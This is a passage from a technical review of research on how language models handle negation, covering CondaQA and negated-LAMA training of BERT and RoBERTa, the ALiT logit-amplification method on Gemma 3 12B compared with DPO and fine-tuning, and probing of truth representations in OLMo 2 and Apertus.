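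The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to a million examples, then on CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages that contain a negation. CondaQA also includes edited passages that reword the negation, change its scope or remove it. The consistency score is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly for the original passage and all three edits. The table shows the effect of training models to judge whether one sentence follows another, the task that generally worked better.

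| Model | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Consistency: before | Consistency: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 | 47.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 57.3 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 | 68.0 | 29.6 | 34.0 |

Across both tasks and their combination, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points. The training program used only "not", "n't" and "never", but CondaQA has more than 200 negation cues, including "unlucky" and "a lack of", so the models learned more than how to react to three words. RoBERTa-base improved more on passages without the negation (from 44.1 to 59.6 per cent) than on the original ones (from 50.1 to 57.8). One would expect this if the model had often given the same answer to both versions and now distinguished them better, though better reading in general could also contribute.

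On negated LAMA, RoBERTa-large's error on the Wikidata facts fell from 14.3 to 0.4 per cent. Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach zero error by answering at random whenever it sees a negation. Their own results include a similar problem. When they trained RoBERTa-large on both tasks at once, its error fell to 0.8 per cent, but its accuracy on the original prompts also fell, from 15.5 to 3.7 per cent. Some of the drop in error may have come from this loss of accuracy, since a model can't repeat a fact after "not" if it can no longer recall the fact.

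### Enlarging what "not" already does

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) to correct the weak response they had found in Gemma 3 12B.

An unchanged copy of the model supplies the training targets. For each question, the researchers take its scores for the first token of the answer, with and without the negation, and calculate how much the cue changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. They multiply these changes by a number $\beta$ and add them to the original scores:

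$$\text{target} = \text{original} + \beta\,(\text{negated} - \text{original})$$

With $\beta = 1$, the target is the model's normal response to the negated question. The researchers choose the smallest $\beta$ of at least 1 that makes another token outscore the original answer by a required margin. This margin is a fixed multiple of the gap between the top two scores on the original question, so it grows with the model's confidence.

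The scores in this example are invented:

| | Madrid | Paris | Paris minus Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Negated question | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Target with a margin of half the original gap | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Target with a margin equal to the original gap | 4.7 | 8.7 | 4 |

"Not" lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 1, which isn't enough to change the answer. If the required margin is half the original gap of 4, "Paris" has to end up 2 above "Madrid". Doubling both changes is enough, because "Madrid" then falls by 4 and "Paris" rises by 2. If the model had been more confident and "Madrid" had started at 14, the changes would have to be four times their original size, leaving "Madrid" at 6 and "Paris" at 10.

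The experiments used a margin equal to the full original gap, as in the last row. "Madrid" was ahead by 4, and now "Paris" is ahead by 4. This resembles the change of sign that Asher and Bhar's rule produces, except that their rule applies to the probability that a claim is true rather than to a preference between two words.

The researchers then train the model to match the probabilities that follow from the target scores. If $\tilde p$ is the target distribution and $p_\theta$ the distribution of the model in training, the loss for a question is

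$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{neg}})\,\|\,\tilde p\big) + 4\,L_{\text{orig}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and $L_{\text{orig}}$ penalises any change in the model's answers to original questions.

ALiT does not specify which city the model should name. It promotes whatever "not" already makes more likely, and in Gemma this is nearly always an answer of the right category. If "not" has no effect on the model's output for a question, or if amplifying its effect cannot produce the required margin, the researchers leave $\beta$ at 1 and the target is the model's existing output. Because ALiT can only strengthen a response to "not" that the model already has, it tests the weak-response explanation more directly than the earlier methods do.

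### Four ways to stop saying "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA and tested it on new PopQA questions and on their five other benchmarks. They did the same with unlikelihood training, ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to produce a given alternative, here a random answer to another question of the same kind, while in DPO it learns to prefer that alternative to its original answer. All four methods included the same penalty for changing answers to original questions.

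The table gives percentages. "Right category" is the share of changed answers that belong to the same category as the original. "Diversity" is 100 minus the share of answers in a category that are the most common answer.

| Method | PopQA: changed | PopQA: right category | PopQA: diversity | Others: changed | Others: right category | Others: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
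| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Unlikelihood training and DPO changed the most answers, but about half of their new answers were of the wrong kind. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of PopQA questions on which Gemma changed its answer to one of the right kind. This share was 58 per cent before training. It rose to 96 per cent with ALiT, but fell to 54 per cent with unlikelihood training and 43 per cent with DPO.

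Unlikelihood training has the same weakness here as it had with BERT, since it doesn't specify a replacement. DPO does specify one, but its loss depends only on the difference between two changes:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\gamma\,(\Delta_{\text{Paris}} - \Delta_{\text{Madrid}})\big)$$

Here each $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, $\gamma$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Raising "Paris" by 3 and lowering "Madrid" by 4 gives the same loss as lowering "Paris" by 3 and "Madrid" by 10. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other words, which may not be cities. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers. This effect could explain why Gemma left the answer category,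 although Yoon and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Ordinary fine-tuning kept the answers in the right category, but on PopQA about 92 per cent of the answers within a category were the same answer. The training targets probably encouraged this because they were random answers from other questions, which gave the model almost no reason to answer "Paris" to one question and "Lisbon" to another. The safest policy was to learn which answers were common overall and always give the most likely one.

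Fine-tuning taught the model stock answers to give after "not" without teaching it to exclude the original answer. When the original answer differed from the model's most common answer under negation, fine-tuning raised the share of changed answers from 53.2 to 94.8 per cent. When the two were the same, the share fell from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the share in both groups, to 67.1 and 40.2 per cent respectively. These figures are hard to reconcile with the much higher rates in the table, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the 40.2 per cent figure is right, the model with ALiT still repeated its original answer in most cases where that was also its most common answer under negation.

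ALiT had little effect on Gemma's performance on other tasks. Accuracy on the original questions stayed the same, and the average on four general tests fell from 78.0 to 77.7 per cent, compared with 77.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports a different experiment in which fine-tuning a language model on negation examples also improved its handling of negation, but slightly lowered its performance in mathematics.

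These results support the weak-response explanation, because enlarging the existing effect of "not" was enough to change most answers, but they don't show that the explanation is complete. Ordinary fine-tuning changed just as many answers with targets that ignored the model's own response to "not". The comparison also leaves out a version of ALiT that enlarges every response by the same factor, so we can't tell whether the extra correction for confident answers matters. All the training results come from one model.

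### Changed answers and false claims

A model can change its answer without representing the original claim as false. The ALiT targets contain no judgments of truth, and a model could meet them by learning to pick a strong competitor whenever a question contains "not". Picking a competitor would count as a success even if it were also a correct answer to the original question.

A stricter test is whether the model avoids accepting both a claim and its denial. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism, and "true" again when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. A model that has learned to say "Paris" instead of "Madrid" may still contradict itself in this way.

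Laubrock provides better evidence that training can change how a model judges negated claims. He compared base models with versions that their developers had trained on example conversations. The models had to say whether negated statements about cities and countries were true. His measure is zero if a model's answers don't separate true statements from false ones, negative if it tends to call true statements false and false ones true, and 4.54 if its answers are perfect. Training raised OLMo 2's score from 0.80 to 3.36 and Apertus's from −0.88 to 4.54.

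Training also changed the models' internal vectors. Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, the probe got the truth of the negated statements backwards, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. After the models' training, the scores were 0.69 and 3.05. In the two-direction account, the stronger signal had been whether the city matched the country, and after training it was whether the statement was true.

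This change happened in different places in the two models. When Laubrock copied the trained OLMo 2's vectors for the statement into the base model at layer 12, the base model gained 82 per cent of the improvement. It still gained 75 per cent when the question came after the statement, so training had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement before it processes the question. In Apertus, copying the statement's vectors transferred at most 23 per cent of the improvement, while copying the vectors at later positions, where the model prepares its answer, transferred 96 per cent by layer 10.

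The roughly 940,000 conversations used to train OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false. Laubrock did not test whether these examples caused the improvement. Repeating the training without them would show whether a model needs explicit practice in judging claims or can learn to do so from other conversations.
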